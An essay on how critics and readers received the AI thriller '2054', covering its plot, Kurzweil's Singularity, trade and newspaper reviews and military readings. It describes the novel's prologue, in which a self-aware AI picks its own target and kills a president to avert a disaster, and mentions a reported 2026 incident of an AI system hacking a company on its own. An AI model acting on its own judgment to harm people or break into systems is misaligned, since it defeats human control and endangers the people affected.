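# How critics and readers received "2054", the AI thriller by Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis

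## The novel's plot, its AI breakthrough and what the authors intended

Penguin Press published *2054*, a political thriller by Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis, in March 2024. In the novel, an American president dies after collapsing on camera, the United States comes close to civil war, and several countries race to merge human minds with machines. Ackerman is a novelist and former Marine who served five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. Stavridis is a retired four-star admiral who held NATO's top military command and was later dean of the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs, for five years.

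*2054* is the middle volume of a trilogy that Ackerman and Stavridis planned from the outset. *2034* (2021) is about a war between the United States and China, *2054* is about artificial intelligence, and the third volume is about climate. The third has since appeared as *2084: A Novel of the Climate War*, which Joe Zacks reviewed for the security news site The Cipher Brief in *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*. In *Novels from Negronis*, an Intercontinental Exchange podcast, Stavridis said that he supplied the large ideas and the outlines and that Ackerman wrote the first drafts. They added civil conflict to the plan after AI. In a Carnegie Council book talk, *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), they recalled that they were working on the novel's breakdown of order in Washington when rioters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

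### The plot

The novel is set twenty years after the war in the first book, in which China destroyed San Diego and Galveston with nuclear weapons and the United States did the same to Shanghai and Shenzhen (Kirkus Reviews, 2024). Neither side won, and neither now dominates the world. The old American parties have shrunk so much that their remnants have merged as the Democratic-Republicans. The American Dream Party governs under its founder, President Ángel Castro, a charismatic independent who led the recovery and has grown reluctant to leave office. His supporters call themselves Dreamers, and their opponents are known as Truthers.

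On March 12, 2054, Castro gives a speech in San Diego on the anniversary of the incident that set off the war. He is in his third term and seems about to announce a run for a fourth when he starts to cough, reddens, and falls forward clutching his chest. Within about an hour, Karen Slake, the secretary of press (a cabinet post by this date), has her department cutting and digitally altering the footage, feeding it to social networks and news channels, and using algorithms to bury any talk of a medical emergency. She wants the public to see a president who stumbled after a rousing speech. John "Bunt" Hendrickson, the White House chief of staff, asks what happens if Castro dies and people find out. Slake answers that they will tell another story. Castro does die, and the administration has to admit it. After that, people have little reason to trust any official account of how he died.

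One possible explanation for Castro's death is already circulating in Washington. Major Julia Hunt, a Marine on Hendrickson's staff, has let an opposition senator, Nat Shriver, read a classified assessment of remote gene editing, the novel's invented technology for altering a person's cells from a distance with software. Lily Bao, a financier having an affair with Shriver, knows some of the companies working on it and sees it as a medical advance that could make whole populations resistant to a plague as easily as updating a device. As far as she knows, no one has made it work. But Castro was physically fit, and his death turns out to have been caused by a strange growth on his heart, according to a review in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly.

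The plot then splits in two. In the American half, Truthers and Dreamers disagree about whether there was a murder and take the dispute into the streets. Caltrider (2023), in *'2054' Explores America's Precarious Future in a World Dominated By AI*, mentions attempted coups in Washington and commanders who must decide whether to join or crush them.

In the other half of the plot, White House aides, doctors and technologists hunt for Ray Kurzweil, a real American inventor and futurist who would be 106 by then, because he predicted the breakthrough they suspect is behind Castro's death. The trail leads to an outpost in the Amazon rainforest, according to the summary of *2054* on Elliot Ackerman's website. Sandy Chowdhury, a former White House official from the first book, is dying of a weak heart, and the investment firm he founded has owned several of the companies working on gene editing.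 Nigeria, Japan, China and Brazil join the contest, on the assumption that the first country to make the breakthrough will leave the rest behind.

Kirkus Reviews reveals only that the book ends with a whimper. A reader who signs as "A A" on Goodreads' *2054* page describes the ending explicitly, focusing on Sarah Hunt, Julia's adoptive mother and the officer responsible for launching the American nuclear strikes in *2034*. Hunt is dead before the sequel begins, apparently by suicide. According to this reader, she lives on as the Singularity, brings about peace, influences dreams and keeps a connection with her daughter.

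The account of the novel's central twist comes from one anonymous reader, which is weak evidence, but it fits what the authors have said. They titled the coda "Dreampolitik", and Stavridis told the Carnegie Council audience that some very interesting things come to the characters in dreams, and that by the end a change in perceptions across the nation has its roots in AI itself. Goodreads reader A A calls the resolution of the political crisis the ideal case for a country on the brink of civil war, while another Goodreads reader, Charles, found the last chapter the schmaltziest in the book.

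### Kurzweil's Singularity and what the AI does

Kurzweil set out his idea of the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the source of the novel's epigraph. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. In Kurzweil's use, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, the function is the rate of progress, and technology grows faster and faster until nobody can control it or predict what comes next. He expects machine intelligence to overtake human intelligence and then merge with it.

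Kurzweil predicted that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they created. *Machines of Loving Grace*, which appeared the year after Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still gives both dates as his. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his past predictions at 86 percent accurate, though some independent estimates are much lower. Ackerman and Stavridis set their story nine years after the predicted merger. Stavridis said that in *2054* the Singularity "is not near; it's here," a reference to the title of Kurzweil's earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

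Reviewers defined the Singularity in different ways, and Ackerman and Stavridis have not defined it consistently either. Stavridis has described it both as a merger of the human body with technology and as a convergence of biology, engineering and computing. Ackerman has spoken of molecules and microchips becoming hard to tell apart, and elsewhere of human and technological consciousness being integrated. The second is a much stronger claim, since a pacemaker would go some way towards meeting the first. In the novel, Chowdhury's daughter tells him that microchips and molecules are all the same when she urges him to have a chip put in his wrist.

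The authors add national rivalry to Kurzweil's prediction that "we", meaning humankind, will merge with our machines. In the novel, countries compete to achieve the merger first, and *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb* (2024), an article on Military.com, reports that the authors liken this pursuit to the wartime race for the atomic bomb. Ackerman also uses the merger to connect the two halves of the plot. He told the Carnegie Council that once the line between biology and technology becomes porous, so does the line between lived and manufactured reality, and people can no longer settle what happened to their president.

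Judging by the opening pages and A A's account of the ending, the AI in *2054* is a merged mind with goals of its own, and it kills by a method that any government would like to have as a weapon.

The prologue, "Sentience", is the best evidence for the AI's goals. It is dated March 2051, three years before the speech, and Ackerman and Stavridis write it in fragments broken up by slashes and symbols. A voice tries out "she", "he", "it", "human" and "machine" as names for itself. It runs through all knowledge and all potential outcomes, and settles on a mission related to avoiding a disaster. Then it finds one human, speeds up cell growth inside that person, waits for a crowd, and kills them. Afterwards it withdraws to look for the next option. Nobody gives it an order. The characters spend much of the book asking which state or faction killed Castro, but the first page gives the reader a strong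 hint that the killer chose its own target.

If A A is right about Sarah Hunt, the voice may be partly hers. The assassin would then be a woman who once launched nuclear strikes that ended a war and now kills a president to prevent something worse. A A does not draw this inference, but it would fit a remark Ackerman made on the Intercontinental Exchange podcast. He recalled that Kurzweil's book asks whether robots will inherit the earth and answers yes, but they will be our children. Ackerman said much of the trilogy is about how they become our children, which is why the same families appear in all three books.

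Ackerman and Stavridis have said little about how remote gene editing would work. On the same podcast, Stavridis explained it only by saying that the body replaces many of its cells every few days, so an "entity" able to get into that process could do a great deal of mischief. He said he and Ackerman had started with the idea of a weapon, because they thought somebody would sooner or later turn AI, biotechnology and the Singularity to military use.

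### Cautionary fiction

Stavridis calls the books "cautionary" fiction and denies that they are predictive. He wants to frighten readers while there is still time to work backwards from the catastrophe and avoid it. His models are Cold War stories about conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, above all the film *Dr. Strangelove*, but also *Fail-Safe*, *The Bedford Incident* and Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*. He also lists Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* and *The Hunt for Red October*, even though he says that being compared to Clancy makes his head explode. He objects that Clancy's good guys normally win in the last fifteen minutes, whereas the villain of *2034* is war itself.

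The closest precedent on his list is *The Third World War: August 1985* by Sir John Hackett, a retired British general. In his review of the first novel, *2034*, Steve Ryan (2021) mentions Hackett as an earlier senior figure who turned to fiction to win attention. Ryan thought Hackett's book was a bit clunky as a novel but described well the military technology of the day and how NATO might use it to stop a Soviet invasion.

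Stavridis had written nine works of nonfiction before *2034*, and he has often explained why he turned to fiction. He told the Carnegie Council that readers think harder about an idea when it comes to them through a character they care about. He also said that a novelist needs no footnotes and can imagine much darker outcomes. Far more people read novels, too. He guessed at a thousand readers for a good policy book, compared with 300,000 or 400,000 for *2034*.

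The same wish for freedom explains why the book describes so little future technology. The authors considered a more elaborate world, something like *The Jetsons*, but decided against it. Ackerman compared the book to historical fiction, where a writer would not stop to explain how people baked bread in the 1800s. Stavridis wanted to avoid objections, saying that once a novelist explains the machinery, readers start arguing that some of it won't be possible by 2054.

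A book like this can achieve its stated aim even if its details prove wrong. Hackett's warning was not a bad one just because August 1985 passed without a Soviet invasion. Stavridis made a similar point when a Publishers Weekly interviewer asked about a one-term Pence presidency mentioned in *2034*. He said that the strategic themes have to hold up, but that readers will forgive some misses at the operational level below that and know that the small tactical examples will be hit or miss.

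The rule is sensible and also convenient, because if nobody has merged with a machine by 2054, Ackerman and Stavridis can reply that they never predicted it. But a cautionary novel can still fail, because a reader who never believes in the danger will not take the warning. It therefore helps to judge technical plausibility and dramatic conviction separately, since a novel might have either without the other. Technical plausibility is whether the technology could exist by the date given, and dramatic conviction is whether the story makes a reader believe in the threat and feel it.

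Hackett had an easier job because the weapons he described were real. Remote gene editing is made up, but by Stavridis's rule it probably counts as a tactical detail. Ackerman likens the assassination to the one in *Julius Caesar*, with a piece of technology in place of the dagger, and another exotic murder weapon might have served nearly as well. The Singularity is much harder to replace, because the race between states, the hunt for Kurzweil and (if A A is right) the ending all depend on it. Readers who cannot take it seriously still have the other half of the warning, about doctored footage and a country that cannot agree on how its president died.

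## What professional critics made of the AI and the Singularity

The earliest reviews of *2054* appeared in three trade magazines between December 2023 and February 2024. Trade reviews are a couple of hundred words long and usually come out before the book, to help booksellers and librarians decide what to order. Two of the reviewers discussed the Singularity directly, and they disagreed about whether it was frightening.

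### The trade reviews

Publishers Weekly published the first review, unsigned and warm throughout, on December 6, 2023. The reviewer called the book "another top-shelf thriller" and the results "genuinely chilling", and based this praise on the novel's breadth, with many characters in many nations facing a powerful technology that the world "doesn't fully understand". On this reading, the fear comes from people's ignorance of the technology, so the novel doesn't have to show the technology directly.

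The Kirkus Reviews review, also unsigned, was much less enthusiastic. It appeared online on January 5, 2024, and in the February 1 issue. If the Singularity is the ultimate threat to humanity, the reviewer wrote, it "doesn't come through convincingly on these pages". The reviewer found the stakes "mushier" than in *2034* and harder to turn into a thriller, and summed up the book as "A game effort at a tough theme."

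The Kirkus reviewer's complaint is about how convincing the drama is. The reviewer doesn't call remote gene editing impossible or argue that humans and machines could not merge by 2054, and mentions the idea that a sequence of computer code inflamed the president's aorta only as a question about the plot.

The Kirkus reviewer thought the prologue's slashes and symbols would stop most readers and draw only "the geekiest among us" on to Chapter 1, but urged everyone else to turn the page anyway. Readers who skim the prologue, however, miss the main clue to the killer's purpose, and for much of the book they have a murder and no clear suspect. The baffling prologue could easily be one reason the threat is unconvincing, though the reviewer does not connect the two.

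Publishers Weekly and Kirkus both describe characters facing something they cannot make out, which one reviewer found eerie and the other found vague.

The independent review site Mal Warwick on Books gave the novel three stars. Its view was closer to Kirkus's, and it gave more detailed reasons. Warwick never worked out what remote gene editing was, "other than the obvious". He noted that scientists can already use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, "remotely" in several ways within a laboratory, but that the novel implies a great distance. He also couldn't tell whether a human or an AI was behind the assassination. He thought this lack of clarity weakened a story he otherwise found suspenseful throughout.

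Warwick is only one blogger, but his objection shows how the two kinds of credibility can affect each other. Ackerman and Stavridis left out the technical details to avoid arguments about them, but Warwick wanted them. He had found the technology in *2034* "all too possible", so he doesn't resist military thrillers on principle.

The third trade magazine, Booklist, ran its review on January 1, 2024, according to the bookseller Book and Mortar. In the passage Penguin Random House quotes, the review calls the novel "gripping and imaginative" and "an enjoyable techno-thriller" about the self-destructive potential of human ingenuity. This praise suggests that the story held the reviewer's attention, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer thought the technology could exist. The reference to *human* ingenuity places the danger in what people invent, whereas the AI in the prologue acts on its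 own.

### The newspapers, in the publisher's selection

The evidence for the newspaper reviews, as for Booklist, is praise that the publisher excerpted to sell the book. These excerpts reliably show what the critics liked but not what they disliked. The *Reviews* page on Stavridis's own website is also selective. It reprints the whole Publishers Weekly notice, with an exclamation mark added after "chilling", but leaves out Kirkus, so a visitor who relied on it would think the critics were unanimous.

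James Crabtree, who reviewed the novel for the Financial Times, came closest among the newspaper critics to vouching for the technology. In the American excerpt he calls the book an "ultimately frighteningly plausible vision of a future replete with new technological threats". Penguin's New Zealand page has "version" instead of "vision" and ends the quotation at "future", omitting the technology. Even in the longer quotation, Crabtree applies "plausible" to a whole future, which includes the collapse of the old parties, a government that doctors footage, and Nigeria among the leading powers. He may have found all of that likely and the gene editing far-fetched.

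"Plausible" can also mean different things to a government planner and an engineer. A planner can use a scenario that is merely worth preparing for. During the war on terror, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security asked science fiction authors to brainstorm future threats, and France ran a similar exercise. An engineer would want to know how the weapon works. A reviewer of a geopolitical thriller could reasonably apply the planner's standard, by which remote gene editing only needs to represent some new and untraceable way of killing a leader.

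The historian Simon Sebag Montefiore went further than Crabtree and called the novel "totally plausible". Another historian, Andrew Roberts, wrote that Ackerman and Stavridis "have seen the future". Both men know a great deal about how states behave under strain, so their praise is some evidence that the coups and the near civil war are plausible, but very little evidence that the biology is.

The novelist Hari Kunzru reviewed the book for the New York Times. Penguin's British sales copy quotes one sentence of his, which The Portobello Bookshop repeats: "This kind of fiction can induce a kind of sublime awe" at how intricately the world is connected. Kunzru is describing what a type of fiction can do, although beneath a picture of the cover the sentence looks like a description of reading *2054*. The excerpt alone is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of the novel.

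In a longer excerpt that does name the two novels, Kunzru describes them as tales that extrapolate from the present to "a carefully imagined next five minutes", and as "designed to elicit a little spark of recognition". "Carefully imagined" is a compliment, but the rest describes what such books are for and doesn't show whether Kunzru felt the spark. Penguin could have taken these sentences from an admiring review or an impatient one. The phrase "next five minutes" also fits one half of the novel much better than the other. Most readers in 2024 could recognise doctored video and a public that believes nothing, but a mind that is part human and part machine was much further off.

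Jake Kerridge of the Daily Telegraph found dry wit and philosophical insights into our relationship with technology in the novel, and thought it a satisfying combination of chilling vision and beach read. He also wrote that the book "tells us more about the present than the future". Technical plausibility hardly matters to a critic who reads it that way, because a novel can portray the present well even if nobody can build the technology in it. That reading is generous, but a little awkward for Ackerman and Stavridis, who want readers to fear one particular future enough to avoid it.

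Michael Hainey, in the online magazine AirMail, called the novel taut and chilling, "one part Crichton, one part Clancy". Stavridis dislikes the comparison with Clancy, but the one with Michael Crichton is apt. In *Jurassic Park* and other thrillers, Crichton wrote about technologies that escape their makers' control, though he usually stopped to explain the science and *2054* does not.

New Scientist is the only science publication excerpted on Penguin Random House's American page for the novel, and the quoted column does not assess the book's science. The excerpt, which appears at the top of the page, says the book "sounds thrilling and provocative". It comes from *The best new sci-fi this month*, a column about titles due in March, whose writer was choosing what to read next. The same writer thought that a cyberpunk satire on the list "sounds like fun" and was most excited about a murder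 mystery by Stuart Turton. The column's phrase "profound breakthrough in AI" comes from the publisher's own description of the novel.

### What the critics took the Singularity to be

Publishers Weekly defined the Singularity as the point at which human and machine merge "into a single consciousness". Kirkus defined it as the point at which technology and humanity "become one", which its reviewer admitted was an oversimplification. The definitions are nearly the same, though the Publishers Weekly one is stricter. Millions of people with chips in their wrists might meet the Kirkus definition, but they would still have separate minds. The two reviewers came to opposite verdicts, which such similar definitions cannot explain.

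Science fiction critics often use "the Singularity" to mean something other than people merging with machines. A review of Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons gave two senses of the word, neither of which requires such a merger. One is the point past which the future makes no sense to anyone who lived before it. The other is runaway growth in the rate of progress, as in Kurzweil's account.

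*"2054" by Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis*, a February 2026 review on the small science fiction site Starfarer's Cafe, applies a definition of this second kind to the novel. It describes the Singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence "and begins improving itself without our direction". On that view, the book is about whether AI could become our master as well as our equal.

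The definition of the Singularity changes what a critic has to judge. If it is a merger, the critic has to ask whether a brain and a machine could ever share one mind, and whether the reader feels what a person gains or loses by joining. If it is runaway growth, the critic has to ask whether an AI can improve itself faster than people can follow, and whether the reader feels control slipping away. A scene in which an AI acting on no one's orders kills a president works well for runaway growth. It works much less well for the merger, because it shows the machine's power over a body and almost nothing about what joining it would be like.

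The idea that people living before the Singularity cannot understand it would excuse nearly everything that Warwick and the Kirkus reviewer disliked. It would make sense, for example, that the characters never grasp what killed their president. But a thriller depends on readers knowing what the characters stand to lose, and a novel could be faithful to this definition of the Singularity and still leave those stakes unclear.

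Ackerman and Stavridis make the Singularity the prize in an arms race, and the Kirkus summary calls it a possible "new ultimate weapon". But an intelligence that improves itself and picks its own targets has no owner for other states to threaten or bargain with, as a weapon does, so winning the race may gain a country nothing. Readers who expect a contest over a weapon will wait for someone to win it. That could be one reason the Kirkus reviewer thought the book ended with a whimper, though the reviewer doesn't state this explicitly.

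### The question most reviewers left aside

In *We Are the Borg*, published in *The American Scholar*, the popular science writer Sam Kean reviewed Kurzweil's own book about the Singularity as a forecast. He allowed that many of the predictions could come true "someday", but thought that Kurzweil's insistence that the Singularity is near undermined an otherwise sharp book. He also joked that his review might look silly in the late 2030s, when he would be ten years younger.

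Novelists rarely face that sort of examination. Kurzweil has to defend his dates, while Ackerman and Stavridis make him a character and ask the reader to suppose that he was right. Most of their critics accepted that premise, as critics of fiction normally do, so a favourable review of *2054* is weak evidence that the critic believed in the Singularity.

The Starfarer's Cafe reviewer is the exception, and reached the opposite verdict to Kirkus. This reviewer doubted that the Singularity would come within three decades, but still thought we were approaching it and that the novel could help people make decisions to "ward off our worst fears". The reviewer thought the book was perhaps not among the year's best science fiction, but a good, thought-provoking tale for people who do not usually read the genre. The review is very short and appeared on a little-known site, but it suggests that readers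 who know the genre well may find the ideas less startling than newcomers do.

Penguin's pages quote historians, a novelist and journalists, but no AI researcher or geneticist. Gene-editing tools are molecules that have to get inside a cell to change it, so a geneticist would ask how a distant computer could get them into the president's heart. An AI researcher might be more interested in the prologue, and in whether a real system could reason from a benevolent aim to murder. That question matters more to the novel's warning than how the murder weapon works, but none of the critics quoted here addressed it.

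### The novel's dates and AI in 2026

Critics reviewing the novel in 2024 could only guess how AI would develop over the next two years. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own.

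Mullick's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era* (2026) reports that experts were divided over the claim. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) says some objected that AI was not yet fully autonomous and still relied on human input and control. It uses "singularity" to mean the point at which machine intelligence passes humanity's, and notes that by Altman's account Kurzweil's first milestone, human-level AI, has already arrived. Kurzweil had expected it around 2029.

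The novel's AI wakes in March 2051. If Altman is right, Ackerman and Stavridis set the arrival of machine intelligence about 25 years too late, and even by Kurzweil's original date they were 22 years late. Breaking into a company's computers is very different from stopping a man's heart, but the hacking incident also makes an AI that acts without orders seem less remote than it did when Kirkus reviewed the book.

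Altman was talking about AI, which can outthink people without merging with their minds. Kurzweil still predicts that merger for 2045. If the Singularity means the merger, as Publishers Weekly defined it, his prediction can't be checked for nearly two decades, and the novel's can't be checked until after that.

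## How military and security reviewers read the warning

Reviewers with military backgrounds accepted the Singularity more readily than Kirkus did. None complained that it was vague, and one thought it might come early. But the worries they described were mostly about coups, lost trust and Americans having to choose a side.

### AI or civil conflict

General Joseph Votel, who served 39 years in the US Army and commanded American operations in the Middle East, reviewed the novel for The Cipher Brief. He thinks two factors drive the power struggle after the president's death and reinforce each other. One is a Singularity that is approaching or may have already arrived, and the other is a collapse of trust in the constitutional republic, which leads to civil war.

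That gives AI half the blame, but Votel's conclusion has little to do with AI. He found the ending "surprisingly human" and wrote that "the real secret weapon revealed is character", meaning the traits that lead people to do the right thing for the right reasons. He reads the story as an allegory of the nation's future and wants Americans to avoid its "self-destructive path". Character is a good remedy for the political half of the plot, since honest officials would not have doctored the footage and principled officers would refuse to join a coup, but it would not have saved President Castro from an AI that chose its own target.

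Votel fears that the quest for better technology could be our undoing. His examples are lost privacy, routine disinformation and greater exposure to "malign actors", all harms that people do to one another with machines. He calls the ending "explosive", whereas Kirkus found it anticlimactic, and says that we have already seen the indicators of it. He probably means political violence, since there are no signs of anything like the novel's dead admiral living on as the Singularity.

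Votel discloses that he knows both authors. He met Stavridis when he was a newly promoted one-star general and was "stunned" by his grasp of Latin America, and he later hosted both men to discuss *2034* at Business Executives for National Security, an organisation he led. His praise for them as "visionaries" therefore carries less weight, but his account of what the book is about is less likely to be a favour to friends. Stavridis's *Reviews* page reprints the praise and the remark about allegory, but omits Votel's disclosure and the sentence about character.

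The same page quotes Proceedings, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, as saying that the authors' experience "really shines". The reviewer, J. D. Kristenson, served 25 years in the Navy and now works for the consultancy McKinsey. His full sentence praises their experience at one particular point, just after a passage on the violence brewing in the novel's America. He then admires how Ackerman and Stavridis connect failed coups, from the Reichstag in 1933 to the Kremlin in 1991 and the US Capitol in 2021. The Reichstag is an odd example, because the fire there helped Hitler consolidate his power. The compliment is therefore about coups, but anyone who reads only the excerpt could easily take it as a verdict on the whole book, including the parts about AI.

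Kristenson takes the AI more seriously than Votel does. He thinks *2054* could almost be a sequel to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, though he defines the Singularity by superintelligence and explosive growth and leaves out the merger of humans and machines. He explains that Kurzweil reached his date of 2045 by extrapolating Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kristenson thinks recent progress in AI suggests an earlier date, and as of 2026 that looks like a good guess.

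Even so, he ends his review with politics. He quotes the novel's line "Truth or Dream. There's no place in between" and adds that Americans may not have had to choose yet, but "like the singularity, that choice is coming." He assumes the Singularity is certain and uses it to show that the political choice is too.

Caltrider, a former Marine, wrote his piece for the magazine Coffee or Die more than six months before the novel came out. He says that breakthroughs in AI drive the plot, but he calls the book a character-driven story about war and politics, in which powerful people have about as much control as "a dinghy in a hurricane". He considers *2054* a "soberingly cleareyed forecast" of how a second American civil war might start. Stavridis, however, insists that the books are cautionary and do not predict anything.

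In the sentence quoted on Penguin Random House's page, the reviewer for the national security outlet The SCIF calls the novel part whodunit, part *House of Cards*, part science fiction and "part-klaxon warning". The reviewer doesn't name the danger in that sentence, so The SCIF's reading of the warning is harder to classify.

The novelist Matt Gallagher recommended the trilogy in the Institute for Future Conflict's *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), a reading list from the US Air Force Academy, where he is writer-in-residence. He calls the three books "the gold standard of the genre" and praises their range of military and civilian characters. He doesn't mention AI in that entry, but elsewhere on the list he recommends N. K. Jemisin's *Emergency Skin* and P. W. Singer and August Cole's *Burn-In* to readers interested in overreliance on AI. The omission fits the pattern, though it may mean little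 because he had only a few lines for three novels.

These reviewers may have noticed the civil conflict most because it is what they know best. In *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb*, the Military.com interviewer asked what American troops should do if such a conflict forced them to take sides. Ackerman replied that people in uniform have political beliefs but keep a code of silence about them, and that in the real Civil War the choice was horrible for both sides. Stavridis said he loved that the military "is not the bad guy" in the novel. Veterans can judge whether those scenes are realistic, but they may also enjoy them because they show the military favorably. A general is about as qualified as any other careful reader to judge whether an AI could become conscious and kill a president.

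### How civil conflict entered a book about AI

The reviewers' emphasis is the reverse of the original plan for the book, as Stavridis usually describes it. He told Military.com that the second book was going to be about AI all along, and that events in the United States then "added the piece of it that became civil conflict". On the Intercontinental Exchange podcast, he said that civil conflict "kind of came along later". But on Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen*, he said that he and Ackerman had both AI and civil conflict in mind for the second book from the very beginning.

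The attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, cannot settle which version is right. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council audience that it strongly influenced the chapters on civil conflict, but he couldn't remember whether he and Ackerman had already sketched them. Ackerman thought they were in the middle of them. If he is right, they had already planned to include civil conflict, and the attack shaped a story in progress.

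Ackerman and Stavridis connect their two subjects through the loss of a shared reality. Ackerman told Military.com that it is very difficult for a democratic society to function when people do not broadly agree on what is real. He told the Carnegie Council that Americans already live in two divergent realities with different news sources, and that the novel extends this trend. Stavridis went further and said that there are no trusted sources today. He thought AI might help by checking facts, but that people would then argue about who had written the algorithm.

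This is the authors' most solid claim about AI, and it doesn't depend on the Singularity. Karen Slake's department needs only video editing and control of what people see online. Stavridis told Bergen in 2024 that AI already made it possible to create fake videos and robocalls in the voices of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A reader who thinks remote gene editing is nonsense can still accept that part of the warning, and so can a general who knows little about machine learning. This may be why Votel thought that technology and distrust feed off each other.

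Ackerman and Stavridis disagree with their military readers about how likely the worst outcome is. Stavridis told Bergen that he did not expect American divisions to turn into "a shooting level of civil war". Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, in KALW's *In new novel '2054', technology is advancing* (2024), found the book more optimistic than *2034* about American democracy and whether its institutions would hold. Ackerman agreed, calling institutions the fundamental technology on which the country was built and saying that in the novel they manage to absorb change. Caltrider's forecast of civil war is therefore gloomier than the authors' own reading of their book. Votel, who came away hopeful, is closer to their view.

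Stavridis is less hopeful that anyone can avoid AI. In Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near* (2024), he says that Americans can still avoid great-power competition, civil conflict and a climate disaster. He doesn't include AI, although it is one of the novel's two subjects. When Nikolas Gvosdev, a co-host of the Carnegie Council talk, asked whether some scientific research should be off limits, Stavridis answered that the technology is already here and that we have to steer it as best we can. He therefore treats civil war as something to prevent and AI as something to live with, so readers looking for advice will find his warning about civil war easier to act on.

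### The race for the Singularity

Stavridis told Bergen that the United States has to win the AI race, which is his one firm recommendation about AI. He called the contest "not dissimilar to the race for the nuclear weapon" and said the US lead over China is shrinking because China is putting in more resources. The novel's race has more contenders, but in Publishers Weekly's *Very Dark Scenarios* Stavridis again places AI and biotechnology within the rivalry between the United States and China.

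Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that whoever wins the race to integrate human and technological consciousness will have a vast advantage over everyone else. He said that because this is a zero-sum game, it belongs to great-power politics. In a zero-sum game, one player's gains equal the others' losses. Fox News quotes him making a stronger claim, that the first nation to get there will outpace its rivals so far that "they'll be able to dominate as a nation".

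The argument depends on whoever arrives first keeping the advantage, which Ackerman assumes without defending. He told the Carnegie Council that the winner's knowledge would grow exponentially, but exponential growth alone does not guarantee a lasting lead. Suppose two countries' abilities double at the same rate, but one starts two years after the other. If the doubling takes a year, the leader stays four times ahead. If it takes a month, the leader stays almost 17 million times ahead, which is domination by any standard. In both cases the follower reaches the leader's present level two years later. The leader would lose its advantage if the follower could copy the breakthrough, or if growth levelled off and let the follower catch up.

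The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a lasting lead. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949. Four years of monopoly did not allow Washington to dominate Moscow. The two sides then reached a stalemate in which each could destroy the other, and that stalemate produced the Cold War fiction that Stavridis admires.

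Stavridis offers a better reason to think that the first country to arrive could stay ahead. He told Bergen that a country which loses the race for AI just as quantum computing arrives will find its systems "completely vulnerable". Quantum computers could break some of the encryption in use today. A country that led in both technologies could perhaps use a short lead to read its rivals' secrets and sabotage their laboratories. Ackerman's premise would then hold because the winner had stopped anyone else from catching up.

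Even a permanent lead would not make the game zero-sum. Countries that came second would presumably still want the protection from plagues that Lily Bao hopes for. Stavridis compared AI with the printing press and electricity when he spoke to the Carnegie Council, and nobody had to lose electricity for someone else to gain it. All the players can also lose if the winner creates a mind it cannot control. Rank, however, is zero-sum, because only one country can be first. Ackerman's conclusion follows if governments care most about rank, and great powers often behave as though they do.

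The race can happen even if the premise is false, because governments only have to believe it. Ackerman's argument is therefore stronger as a description of how states would behave than as advice to them. He told Bergen that Washington and Moscow avoided war partly because both had imagined how horrible it would be. By the same logic, a cautionary novel about an AI race should make both sides want to call it off, but Stavridis tells his own side to win.

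Kelly reminded Ackerman and Stavridis of a lesson from *2034*, that the way to beat an enemy's technology is to use none, and they differed slightly on whether it applies to AI. Ackerman thought it still did, at least in the sense that people can learn from how earlier generations adapted to new inventions. Stavridis said that this time "you have to match your opponent's technology", because AI is too profound for anyone to stay out of it and hope for the best.

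### Governments or companies

Tatiana Serafin, the other co-host of the Carnegie Council talk, doubted that governments would be running the race. She said governments seem to be "driving the bus" in the novel, but the news is full of Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and technology companies, and her students often tell her that TikTok is driving.

Ackerman replied that the book includes business through the Tandava Group, Sandy Chowdhury's private equity empire. He said governments act as "the propellant" for the technologies they want to bet on, and that the stakes are so high that the contest eventually becomes one between nations. Gvosdev agreed, noting that people in Washington are now comfortable talking about industrial policy and no longer simply leave technology to Silicon Valley.

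The reply explains why governments would want control, but not how they would get it. Companies also compete for prizes that only one of them can win, so a zero-sum contest doesn't have to be between states. The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weak. The American government paid for the bomb, owned it and decided when to use it. President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima, whereas Altman, the head of a company, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.

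That supports Serafin's view of who is in charge for now, although a government that came to share Ackerman's view of the stakes could still try to take over. She and Ackerman both assumed that somebody would be in control, but nobody was in control in the OpenAI hacking incident, which makes it closer to the novel's prologue than to either of their positions.

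## Readers' ratings and the comparison with "2034"

In 2021 Kirkus Reviews gave *2034* a star, the magazine's mark for exceptional books. Its reviewer wanted national leaders to read the novel, suggested a Mandarin translation, and found it hard to imagine a sequel. Three years later Kirkus reviewed the sequel, *2054*, and liked it much less. Readers also rated *2054* lower than the first book, though some preferred it. Several of the faults readers found in *2054* were already in *2034*, but they seem to have hurt that book's reception less.

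### The same outlets on both books

Kirkus Reviews (2024) attributed the difference to the stakes, which were "brutally clear, with millions of lives on the line" in *2034* and "mushier" in *2054*. In the magazine's summary of *2034*, China blacks out the United States and sinks several American ships, expecting a limited war and a total victory, and the dead soon number in the millions. Readers always know what will happen if the next decision goes wrong. In *2054*, it is much harder to say what happens to a country that comes second in the race for the Singularity.

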